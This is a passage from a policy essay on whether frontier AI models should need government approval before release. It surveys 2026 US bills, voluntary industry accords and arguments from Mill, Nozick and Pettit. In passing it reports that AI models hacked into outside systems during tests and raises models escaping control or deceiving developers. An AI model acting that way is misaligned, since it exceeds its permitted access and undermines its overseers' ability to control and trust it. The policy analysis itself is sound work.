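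Carpenter and Ezell also point to Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for risk that nobody can express as a probability. A drug trial can show that 2 patients in 100 develop a rash. No similar trial gives the chance that a model escapes its developer's control, so an agency has no figure to weigh against the model's benefits. Gardiner thinks precaution makes the most sense in this situation. The uncertainty strengthens the argument for requiring approval, but it also makes it harder for the agency to decide well.

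AI can also harm people who never used it, such as the victims of a hacker who had a model's help. A trial with willing users would not reveal that harm, whereas a drug's side effects mostly fall on the patient, who agreed to take it. Finally, one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third build it into a product, so approving the first company's work leaves the rest unexamined. This is no reason to prefer lawsuits to approval, since a victim would have similar trouble working out which of the three to sue.

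The two authors did not reject approval outright, but they thought governments should first learn from other forms of AI regulation and improve their testing. The pre-release testing in the June 2026 executive order could provide some of that experience.

### Who may choose a risk that others bear

Supporters in American politics rarely cite Jonas, but they make a similar argument about gambling with other people's lives. Casar, the House sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence, objects to "a few billionaires" building something that, by their own admission, endangers huge numbers of people, according to Scripps News in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has himself put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing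 AI's worst harms* (2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the same reporter that what the companies are doing is "comparable to playing Russian roulette".

Nobody has measured these odds, and Amodei's figure is a personal guess. The moral objection still holds, because it concerns who makes the guess and who lives with the result. Casar also said that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry" (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

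In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen said that tech companies "cannot be allowed to set their own rules" on the safety of their products. The coalition asked for enforceable government standards, mandatory independent audits, and federal rules that leave states free to go further, but it did not ask for licensing. The belief that companies should not choose the public's risks supports public rules, but those rules could be standards that companies must meet without needing prior approval.

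Some supporters of prior approval want rules to apply before harm occurs because they believe nothing could compensate for a catastrophe. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, reaches a similar conclusion by considering smaller disasters. In an interview for Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, he called talk of human extinction "over the top" and worried instead about swarms of AI agents taking over a banking system, a water system or a hospital. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back", he said.

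Together, the two beliefs call for a public decision before harm occurs. Prior approval is one way to make that decision, and a power to block dangerous models is another. Supporters of approval therefore need a further reason to prefer it, and the best one is that it gives companies an incentive to produce evidence. A company that needs approval has to show that its model is safe, whereas an agency that can only block models has to find the danger itself.

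### The proposals in Congress

Most congressional proposals in 2026 stop short of requiring prior approval. A useful test is whether a developer could release a finished model if officials did nothing.

The mildest of them require only access to models. Warner's Secure AI Act, from July, would make developers give the NSA access to a model at least 21 days before its commercial release. As King & Spalding explain in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, the developer would not need the agency's approval or have to fix any problems the agency found. The review would be compulsory, unlike the executive order's, but it could be shorter.

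A bill from Senator Warner's office (2026), also from July, would set up testing before public release. It defines a frontier model by what the model can do, or could do after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. This avoids Salvador's problem of a computing threshold that also catches safe models, but someone would have to test a model's abilities to find out whether the testing law applies to it.

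Warner later introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with fellow Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. It would create an AI Safety Board and require 45 days of access to a model before release. That is more than twice the delay in the Secure AI Act and gives testers a much better chance of finding a hidden ability. But unless the law also lets someone block the release, the developer can release the model on day 46 whatever the testers have found.

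The Senate draft goes further by letting the government block certain models that it judges unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers of the most advanced models would also have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The draft would override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised these terms, which Reuters had obtained. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, has been negotiating the draft with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

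Negotiators also discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Companies would have to produce evidence on request, much as they do in an approval system. But a company could release its model without waiting for the request, so the draft's default is still permissionless innovation. The Senate draft is nonetheless stricter than Anthropic's draft bill because the government could stop a model first and leave the company to sue, whereas under Anthropic's bill it would have to persuade a judge beforehand.

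Warner said in September that the bill was well-intentioned but that much of it dealt with reporting incidents after they happen. That description is hard to reconcile with a power to block releases. By mid-September the negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing about how much power the government should have.

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six principles for governing frontier AI on 7 October. As MeriTalk reported in *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set safety standards for AI systems capable of causing catastrophic harm. Independent auditors would verify that developers meet the federal safeguards before they release a covered model. Government and outside experts would test models continuously, and developers would have to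 report events such as losing control of an agent. Cantwell also wants a direct line to China for AI emergencies.

Her framework would require an audit before release, which changes the default in a way the Senate draft does not. A developer whose audit was unfinished would presumably have to wait. Because the check would be made by an auditor and not a public authority, this is compulsory inspection and not quite prior approval. It would become prior approval if an agency had to accept the audit. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, an article from the Washington research organisation Brookings, proposes that version. Every frontier model would need a government licence based on an independent audit against neutral technical standards. The agency would decide and the auditors would do most of the technical work, which could ease the shortage of government experts.

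Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, developers would submit their plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before building an advanced model, and would need its final approval before releasing the model to the public. They would also need a federal charter, a form of developer licence, and would have to open their systems, staff and facilities to regulators. Of the 2026 proposals, this one comes closest to Salvador's sequence of checkpoints.

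The bill adds prohibitions to that sequence that no evidence could lift. It would permanently ban superintelligence, and Casar said it would also ban models with "precursor" abilities, such as helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people, or modifying their own functions. A company that broke the rules could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology for destruction. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, a term the sponsors took from laws against developing nuclear weapons. The bill would probably face a free-speech challenge.

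The bill's reach depends heavily on definitions that its sponsors have worded differently. The one-page summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The press release of 23 September, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The difference is large, because some people would say that the best current models already match humans across a broad range of tasks. Any fluent chatbot can also deceive somebody. Casar promised that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", but either prohibition, read strictly, could cover models that people use today.

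| Proposal, from mildest to strictest | Before release | If officials do nothing | Prior approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Board bill (Warner, Schatz, Kim) | 45 days of government access | The developer can release the model after 45 days | No, unless somebody can also refuse |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | A duty to design against catastrophic risks | The developer can release the model | No, but the government can block a release |
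| Cantwell principles | An independent audit against federal standards | The developer still needs the audit | Partly, because an auditor and not an agency controls the checkpoint |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Plans filed before development, then final federal approval | The model stays off the market | Yes, alongside a ban and a pause |

The House's American AI Security Act falls between Cantwell's principles and the Sanders-Casar bill in strictness, because its missed-deadline clause weakens what would otherwise be close to a veto.

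### Where the proposals stand

Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026. The Senate talks were the most likely to produce a bipartisan law, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks had stalled. Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. On 4 December, the Associated Press still found no clear consensus in Congress on what a final bill should include.

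Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in both houses in September. The Associated Press reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. But the bill was unlikely to win broad support even among people who shared its aims. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Sanders was still promoting the bill on the Senate floor in the first week of December.

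Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Conditions will be friendlier then, because Democrats won both houses in November. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, so her principles have a better chance of becoming a bill than before the election. However, Democrats disagree about whether to license models, charter companies or rely on liability, according to the National Law Review.

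A federal approval requirement would also be hard to pass. Lau and colleagues put the new Senate majority at 56 to 44, and most bills need 60 votes to end debate if senators filibuster, so the requirement would need at least four Republican votes. President Trump opposes binding safety mandates, and if he vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

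## Positions between the two defaults

Some writers on AI policy reject both defaults. They think permissionless innovation offers no good way to deal with a catastrophe, and that an agency with a veto over every powerful model would be dangerous in itself or would regulate badly. Most want governments and outside experts to know much more about frontier AI but would leave release decisions to developers.

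These views are hardest to defend when the extra knowledge reveals a danger. Suppose that a week before a launch, an outside auditor finds that a simple trick makes the new model give expert help with a biological weapon. The engineers need two months to fix the flaw, but the chief executive wants to launch on time because a rival is about to launch. An agency with the power of prior approval would refuse to allow the launch, but under the views below, a delay depends on whether anyone can overrule the chief executive.

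### Dean Ball's exception for catastrophe

According to Dean Ball's online *Biography*, he was Senior Policy Advisor for AI and Emerging Technology at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the main staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the current American strategy on AI. He now works for OpenAI, which new rules would bind. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile, lists him as Head of Strategic Futures there and a non-resident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He wrote the essays discussed here between April and June 2026, before he started at OpenAI on 6 July.

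In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, from his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", including new laws on algorithmic pricing or discrimination and a pause in development. He also dislikes how American judges and juries have begun to second-guess software design, so he relies less on lawsuits than Dickinson does. His one exception is catastrophic risk, by which he means extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing an advanced system. He is sceptical that AI will turn on humanity by itself.

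Ball's economic argument for the exception is that a company can't pay for damage greater than its own value. He imagines an attacker using a model to do $5 trillion of damage when the company that made it is worth $800 billion. If the chance of such an attack were 1 in 1,000, the expected damage would be $5 billion, but the company's expected loss would be only $800 million, so it would have reason to spend far too little on prevention. Ball concludes that companies have little incentive to avoid such harms if doing so is costly now. That is a bit strong, since the owners would still lose everything, but the company's expected loss would be far smaller than the expected damage.

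Ball also predicts that security officials will take an interest in any model that could serve as a weapon, since national defence is one of the reasons for having a state at all. If nobody has defined their role by then, he fears that they will take control of frontier AI and keep it from the public. He thinks libertarians who deny the risk will only delay this briefly. He would rather set narrow limits on the state's role now.

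Ball argues against an approval agency in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, which he wrote in April after Anthropic announced that it would not generally release Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. He thought Mythos showed that laissez-faire was "unlikely to work" for AI the way it had for the internet. But he doubted that one licensing body could deal with every risk of a general-purpose technology. He also thought that the industry and its opponents would both put political pressure on the agency, and that it would hold too much power over something so fundamental.

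Ball wants developers to be open about a few serious dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that act on their own for long periods, and he wants government agencies to test for national-security risks. If an agency can test for those dangers, it could also license models for those dangers alone. Ball would still object that the agency could abuse its veto, which is the stronger objection.

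Instead of a licence, Ball proposes a national version of the laws in California and New York that make frontier developers publish their policies for catastrophic risks. The government would also fund specialised testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models. Private organisations would inspect the largest developers, check whether their safeguards match their claims, and answer federal officials' questions. Ball names METR, Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) as early examples. His biography says he advises METR and AVERI.

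In his June essay, *What Should Be Done*, he also calls for a clear safety standard. Without one, he argues, officials will keep refusing releases because they can't tell when a model is safe enough. He does not think experts can work out the standard in advance, so he wants companies to release models with tight safeguards, watch how people use them at scale, and adjust. This is a sensible way to improve a model that stays on the company's own computers, but it is much less useful for published weights, which the company can't recall and adjust.

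In the bioweapon case, Ball's April proposals would let the auditor report the flaw and let federal officials ask about it, but would give no one the power to stop the launch. The company might not be breaking the law by launching, unless the law also required it to follow its published safety policy.

### Auditors with something to withhold

Some supporters of private oversight would give auditors more leverage. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the AI policy researcher Keller Scholl describes a plan from Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball has been a policy fellow. The government would set the safety outcomes it wants and license independent verification organisations. Certification by these organisations would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain partial protection from liability.

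Under this plan, the auditor who finds the bioweapon flaw can refuse a certificate, but the company may still launch without the legal protection. The government can revoke a careless auditor's licence but cannot block a model. Losing the protection would deter the chief executive only if the company feared lawsuits enough, and Ball's own example suggests that it fears them too little when the harms are largest.

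Scholl thinks the plan would fail even at certification. He compares it with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their bundled loans, and an agency that withheld the top rating would lose the business to a more lenient competitor. The government had certified those agencies too, but the penalties came years later and never threatened their survival. AI developers would likewise shop for the fastest and cheapest auditor.

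A legislature could reduce this danger by having an agency assign the auditor and by funding audits through a levy on the whole industry. These measures wouldn't help auditors who lack good tests, and Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down*, shares Ball's forecast that the state will take control of AI, and thinks resistance is mostly futile. He argues that governments will not let just anyone use dangerous models, and that they can control AI more easily than they could control the printing press because it depends on large data centres and vulnerable investors. He calls his attitude "optimistic fatalism" and proposes dividing the coming power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government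 and third parties. Several institutions might then have a say over the flawed model, which would protect companies from one capricious official but could also leave each institution waiting for another to act.

### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), the legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock question the idea that safety must come at the expense of innovation. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend lavishly on building the capacity to regulate well later.

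The plan relies on four assumptions. The first is that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. The third is that such a technology, with both military and civilian uses, will need some government oversight, and the fourth is that the institutions to provide that oversight take years to build. Together these assumptions give a reason to start hiring now, but someone who rejects the first has little reason to accept the plan.

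The second assumption is their case against detailed rules today. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. California's vetoed AI bill, SB 1047, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Rules also tend to stay in place once adopted, so an early mistake can last.

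The fourth assumption is their argument against waiting. An agency can't recruit scarce experts or set up secure testing in the middle of an emergency. An unprepared government may also regulate more harshly when it finally acts, so they think companies also benefit from a competent regulator.

Most of their proposals concern information and staff. Developers would publish some safety information and report more sensitive details to the government. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and later officials abandoned would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Auditors would check whether each company's safety policy was adequate and whether the company followed it. The law would protect employees who reported serious dangers to a federal agency, even if their employer had broken no law. Governments would pay enough to compete for experts and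 would help companies protect model weights from foreign spies.

The word "radical" refers to the spending. Winter and Bullock argue that when the stakes are this high, a measure can be worth its cost even if it has a 95% chance of achieving nothing. This gambles with taxpayers' money, but they consider losing that money far less harmful than stifling innovation.

Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broader emergency powers, which would help in a crisis, because they think the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic shows how officials can abuse them. They say the department used authorities meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish the company over a contract negotiation. They concede that a real emergency might call for the same kinds of action.

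This restraint is a drawback if the government has little time to act. Under their plan, the government would probably learn of the bioweapon flaw, and its experts would understand it. But unless an existing law applied, the government could only ask the company to wait. Congress would have to create a new power to force a delay, and the essay notes that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects President Trump's veto to remain an obstacle even after the Democrats' victory in November.

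Good preparation can help an agency understand a danger sooner, but it can't make Congress agree on a remedy any faster. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, estimate that AI capabilities in cybersecurity double every five months. At that rate, if Congress took 15 months to pass a law after the first alarming test, models would be eight times as capable by that measure by the time the law passed.

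Winter and Bullock mention conditional rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs, as a partial solution. Congress could now pass a power to delay releases that would take effect only if, for example, two independent laboratories confirmed that a model gave substantial help with a biological weapon. Fist, Khan and colleagues propose something similar for AI systems that do AI research. The government would set danger thresholds in advance and, if a system crossed one, give companies incentives to move resources to safer work. They warn that this will be impossible without preparation now, though they aren't certain that slowing development would do more good than harm.

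With a conditional power in place, officials could stop the flawed model. But somebody has to decide when the condition is met, and a company with billions at stake will contest that decision. Such a law also has to pass before the crisis, so it faces the same obstacles in Congress as any other binding rule.

Winter and Bullock want governments to help companies guard model weights because officials have little control over a model once its weights are stolen. Officials also have little control once a company publishes the weights, so optionality is a reason to treat published weights more strictly than ordinary releases.

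### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The accord that President Trump and six AI company executives signed on 29 September is a lighter arrangement. It is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Several of these companies had recently disclosed that their models had got into outside systems during tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

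The document sets out four layers of checks, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
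3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they reveal.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

This arrangement falls between the two defaults because no public authority decides whether a model is released, but the companies have publicly accepted outside checks and agreed that those checks might become law. Its signatories interpret it differently. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

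The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the accord a qualified welcome. Juan Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation. The companies choose their own auditors, who need no government licence. Londoño notes that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks its promises, but complains that the accord leaves the government's role unclear. The accord appeals from a libertarian point of view because it brings outside scrutiny to the industry without giving any official a veto.

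How much the commission could do depends on the pact's wording. A former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investments examined the text in *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless*, from Homeland Security News Wire. The companies write that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Government lawyers strike such words from binding agreements because nobody can show that a company has violated them. The companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly, but they also say they are "committed" to the controls and audits. The commission could easily act against a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor, but would find it much harder to act against one with a lenient auditor.

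The wider objection is that the firms police themselves. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the firms can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord names no common auditor and no testing method, as Business Standard reports in *US AI accord*. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives could in the same way overrule an internal team like the one in the second layer when it finds a problem.

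Under the accord, the auditor in the bioweapon case would report the flaw to the board committee, which would have to see that the company fixed it, though not necessarily before the launch. The directors could delay the launch, and some boards would. But directors also answer to shareholders, and delay can be very expensive. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and can't cancel about 80% of it. The article argues that such commitments create a powerful incentive against any pause.

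In November, six governments and ten companies backed a later voluntary pledge, the Paris call for AI safety and security, under which the companies agreed to shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the signatories, but Google, Meta and the US government had not signed, and nobody had explained how the signatories would enforce the pledge.

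A private body could hold a veto if the law gave it one. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry organisation that would test advanced models before release. The idea comes from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. These penalties work because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to the authority, and a government agency supervises it. If no law required membership in an AI version, a company told not to launch a flawed model could resign and launch it anyway.

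## Liberty: freedom to build and freedom from imposed risk

For Thierer, the central issue is that whoever can veto a launch can take away someone else's freedom to act. Permissionless innovation "is just about freedom", he says in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, and he calls precaution the "mother, may I" approach to policy. On this view, having to ask is a loss even when the answer is yes, because a free adult shouldn't need an official's permission to make something.

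Supporters of prior approval argue from freedom too. When Russell compares the AI companies' conduct to Russian roulette, he is objecting both to the risk of death and to imposing it on people who never agreed to it. Those people have lost control over something important even if the harm never happens.

### Mill's register of poisons

John Stuart Mill discussed the sale of poisons in the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). Victorian shops sold arsenic as rat poison, and a few customers used it to murder relatives. Mill wrote that the government could rightly ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder. But people also want it for innocent and useful purposes, and a restriction on murderers restricts these buyers too. He added that governments can abuse a power to prevent crime more easily than a power to punish it, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier.

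Mill accepted compulsory warning labels, since no buyer can wish not to know that a substance is poisonous. He objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale because this would make poison always expensive, and sometimes impossible, to get for legitimate uses. He preferred what Jeremy Bentham had called "preappointed evidence", meaning evidence that people must create in advance in case a court needs it. The seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the kind and amount of poison, and the buyer's stated purpose. Where there was no prescription, the law might also require a witness. These rules would delay honest buyers by only a few minutes and would leave a record if a murderer bought poison. Britain had required a similar register for arsenic since 1851.

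For AI, the doctor's certificate resembles prior approval, and the register resembles a duty to know one's customers. A company would check the identity of anyone who wanted a model's strongest hacking or biology abilities, ask how they planned to use them, and keep a record that investigators could consult after a crime. Everyone else could use the model without waiting for an agency's approval. The rule applies before any harm occurs, but the company still decides whether to release the model.

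The parallel with a poison register holds only if the company controls access to its model. If it publishes the model's weights, a register can record who downloads them from the company but not who receives copies later. A register also deters people mainly through fear of getting caught, so it would do little to stop a terrorist who expects to die or a hacker whose own government protects him. And a log of chatbot conversations reveals far more about a person than a record of buying arsenic. Limiting the register to a few dangerous abilities would reduce the loss of privacy, but the company would still have to watch requests closely enough to spot the dangerous ones.

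Mill gives the builder less support than Thierer might like. He regarded trade as "a social act", and he objected to restrictions on poison because they infringe the liberty of the buyer, not the seller. An AI company that invoked Mill against an approval rule would therefore have to argue from its customers' liberty rather than its own. Mill also wrote that "a definite risk of damage" to other people takes a case out of the province of liberty and into that of morality or law. He would warn an adult about to cross a bridge that might be unsafe and then let him cross, because the danger is his own. That reasoning doesn't cover a model that could help start an epidemic, because the model endangers other people.

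### Nozick on compensation for risk

The philosopher Robert Nozick offered a stricter theory of individual rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known modern defence of libertarianism. He pictured rights as boundaries around each person that nobody may cross without consent. Chapter 4 deals with acts that might cross a boundary but probably won't. Society could forbid such an act, permit it and make the person compensate anyone harmed, or permit it only if the person compensates everyone exposed to the risk, harmed or not.

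Defenders of permissionless innovation mostly rely on compensating people after they are harmed. Nozick objected that if anyone could break your arm as long as he paid for it, you would live in fear, and so would many people whose arms were never broken and who would never be compensated. Paying afterwards also deprives the victim of the chance to bargain for a share of the gains. And full compensation, as Nozick defined it, leaves the victim no worse off than he would otherwise have been, which is impossible if the victim has died.

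Paying everyone at risk sounds fairer, and for some risks it is at least conceivable. In the earlier example, a model has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a pandemic that kills a million people. Spread over 8 billion people, that is about a 1 in 1.6 million chance of dying for each person. American transport officials have valued safety measures at roughly $13 million for each death the measures are expected to prevent. At that rate, the company would owe each person about $8, or $65 billion in all.

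If the disaster would kill everyone, at the same odds, the company would owe $65,000 per person, or $520 trillion, which is more than four times what the world produces in a year. Even that figure is too low, because the $13 million comes from how people treat tiny risks to themselves. It is a poor guide to what anyone would accept for a 1 in 200 chance of losing their family, their country and all future generations.

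A libertarian who forbade every act that risks a harm beyond compensation would leave nobody free to do much, because driving, flying and heating a house with gas all carry some chance of harming a stranger. There has to be a threshold of acceptable risk, and Nozick could not find a principled way for the natural-rights tradition to set one. That tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates somebody's rights. Because it sets no minimum size for a certain harm, it gives no guidance on how probable a harm must be before risking it violates someone's rights.

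The threshold therefore has to come from outside the theory, whether from custom, a vote or a comparison of costs and benefits. This helps explain why people with similar libertarian principles disagree about frontier AI. Thierer wants the state to act in advance only when harm is highly probable. Ball, who describes himself in Hyperdimensional as a libertarian "in most ways that matter for policy", accepts regulation of catastrophic risks.

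Nozick also asked what society owes the people it restrains. His example is a man with epilepsy who might drive all his life without having a seizure at the wheel. Nozick argued that others may ban him from driving to protect themselves, but must compensate him for the resulting disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis. He tentatively limited this duty to bans on common, important activities that are unusually dangerous when the restrained person does them. He did not want to compensate people for being forbidden to play Russian roulette on unwilling others.

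Very few organisations train frontier models, so on Nozick's principle the government would probably owe a laboratory nothing for stopping it from doing so. Users, including the ordinary businesses that now build products on these models, have a better claim to compensation. When Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers lost access through no fault of their own. A government that followed Nozick would consider paying some of their costs of switching to another model.

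*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that limits on AI releases burden innocent parties, both the companies that make tools and the public that benefits from them, in order to stop a small number of criminals. The essay comes from AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread and cause problems much as earlier technologies did. Because of the burden on innocent parties, the essay holds such limits to a higher bar, and to a still higher one if the government acts before anyone has demonstrated harm or bypasses the normal legislative process. It also challenges supporters to say whether they would stop at limits on published weights, at approval for every new model, or at restrictions on where AI researchers may travel.

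This is a fair challenge to anyone who proposes a licensing law. The description of companies as innocent toolmakers is less convincing, because a developer chooses which abilities to train into a model, how much to test it and whether to publish the weights. The developer is responsible for those choices even if a criminal is responsible for the attack.

### Pettit on power without control

Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, would ask both sides whether anyone is subject to another's arbitrary power. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defines freedom as the absence of such subjection. He gives the example of a slave whose kind master never interferes. On the usual view, which treats freedom as the absence of interference, the slave is free. Pettit disagrees, because the master could change his mind at any time and the slave has to keep him happy. A law can interfere with people without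 dominating them in this way, provided that they control it and it has to serve their common interests.

A regulator who could refuse a model for any reason or none would dominate an AI company even if he approved every application. The company's executives would hesitate to criticise the government because their next product would depend on his goodwill. This explains what is wrong with "mother, may I" better than Thierer's account, because the wrong lies in depending on somebody's whim rather than in having to ask. The danger would grow if the state also controlled the technology, as Ball fears.

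The same reasoning applies to the companies. If an AI company alone may decide how much risk to impose on the public, the public depends on the goodwill of its executives. This is true even if they are conscientious and test their models thoroughly, just as people under a kind master still depend on his kindness. A voluntary safety pledge doesn't change the relationship, because the company can drop it. Customers whom a company treats badly can switch to a rival, but switching doesn't protect them from the risk of an engineered epidemic.

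Pettit's theory supports public control over grave risks, but it also limits the form that control may take. An agency that published its criteria, met deadlines, gave written reasons and answered to an independent court would leave a company much freer than one that made unexplained phone calls, even if it blocked more models. But regulators can only follow clear criteria if they have clear tests, and nobody yet has a good test for whether a model will deceive its developers. Until such tests exist, an approval agency would have to rely heavily on its staff's judgement, which would bring back some of the arbitrary power that Pettit wants to remove.

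### Code as speech

American courts protect the freedom to publish far more strongly than the freedom to trade, so opponents of prior approval would like AI to count as speech. Their favourite precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The government treated strong encryption as a munition, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program. He sued in 1995. A federal judge agreed that source code, the human-readable form of a program, is speech, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld her decision by two votes to one. The panel reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. It found that the licensing rules were a prior restraint that gave officials too much discretion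 and applicants no prompt way to reach a court.

That opinion has no force as precedent because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999, when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government relaxed its encryption rules a few months later, and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein challenged the new rules, but in 2003 a court dismissed his case because he faced no real threat of enforcement.

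Other appeals courts have since treated code as speech, but courts can still restrict it. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cites the Second Circuit's 2001 decision in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, which held that code qualifies as speech because a person can often read and assess the information in it. But the court also upheld an order that stopped the publisher of a hacker magazine from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not the ideas it expressed. A government that restricted model weights could make the same argument, and Mark and Scher doubt that weights count as speech.

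If a court treated a release as speech, the approval procedure would matter as much as the danger the release posed. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to act quickly, go to court itself and bear the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft bill would come close to meeting those conditions because it sends the government to a judge first. The Senate draft would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge because it leaves the company to sue, and an approval process without a deadline would be more vulnerable still.

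Courts have occasionally allowed a prior restraint when they feared an irreversible mistake. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, partly because wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. The restraint, like a restriction on releasing model weights, was useful only until someone else published the material.

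### Does running an AI service count as speech?

Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman apply the free-speech argument to the bill to ban superintelligence. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) describes the bill as an unprecedented expansion of government power over "technology and speech". The institute's *AI, free speech, and America’s real advantage over China* argues more broadly that AI models are, in an important sense, "made of speech", and that competition between rival models works better than prior restraint.

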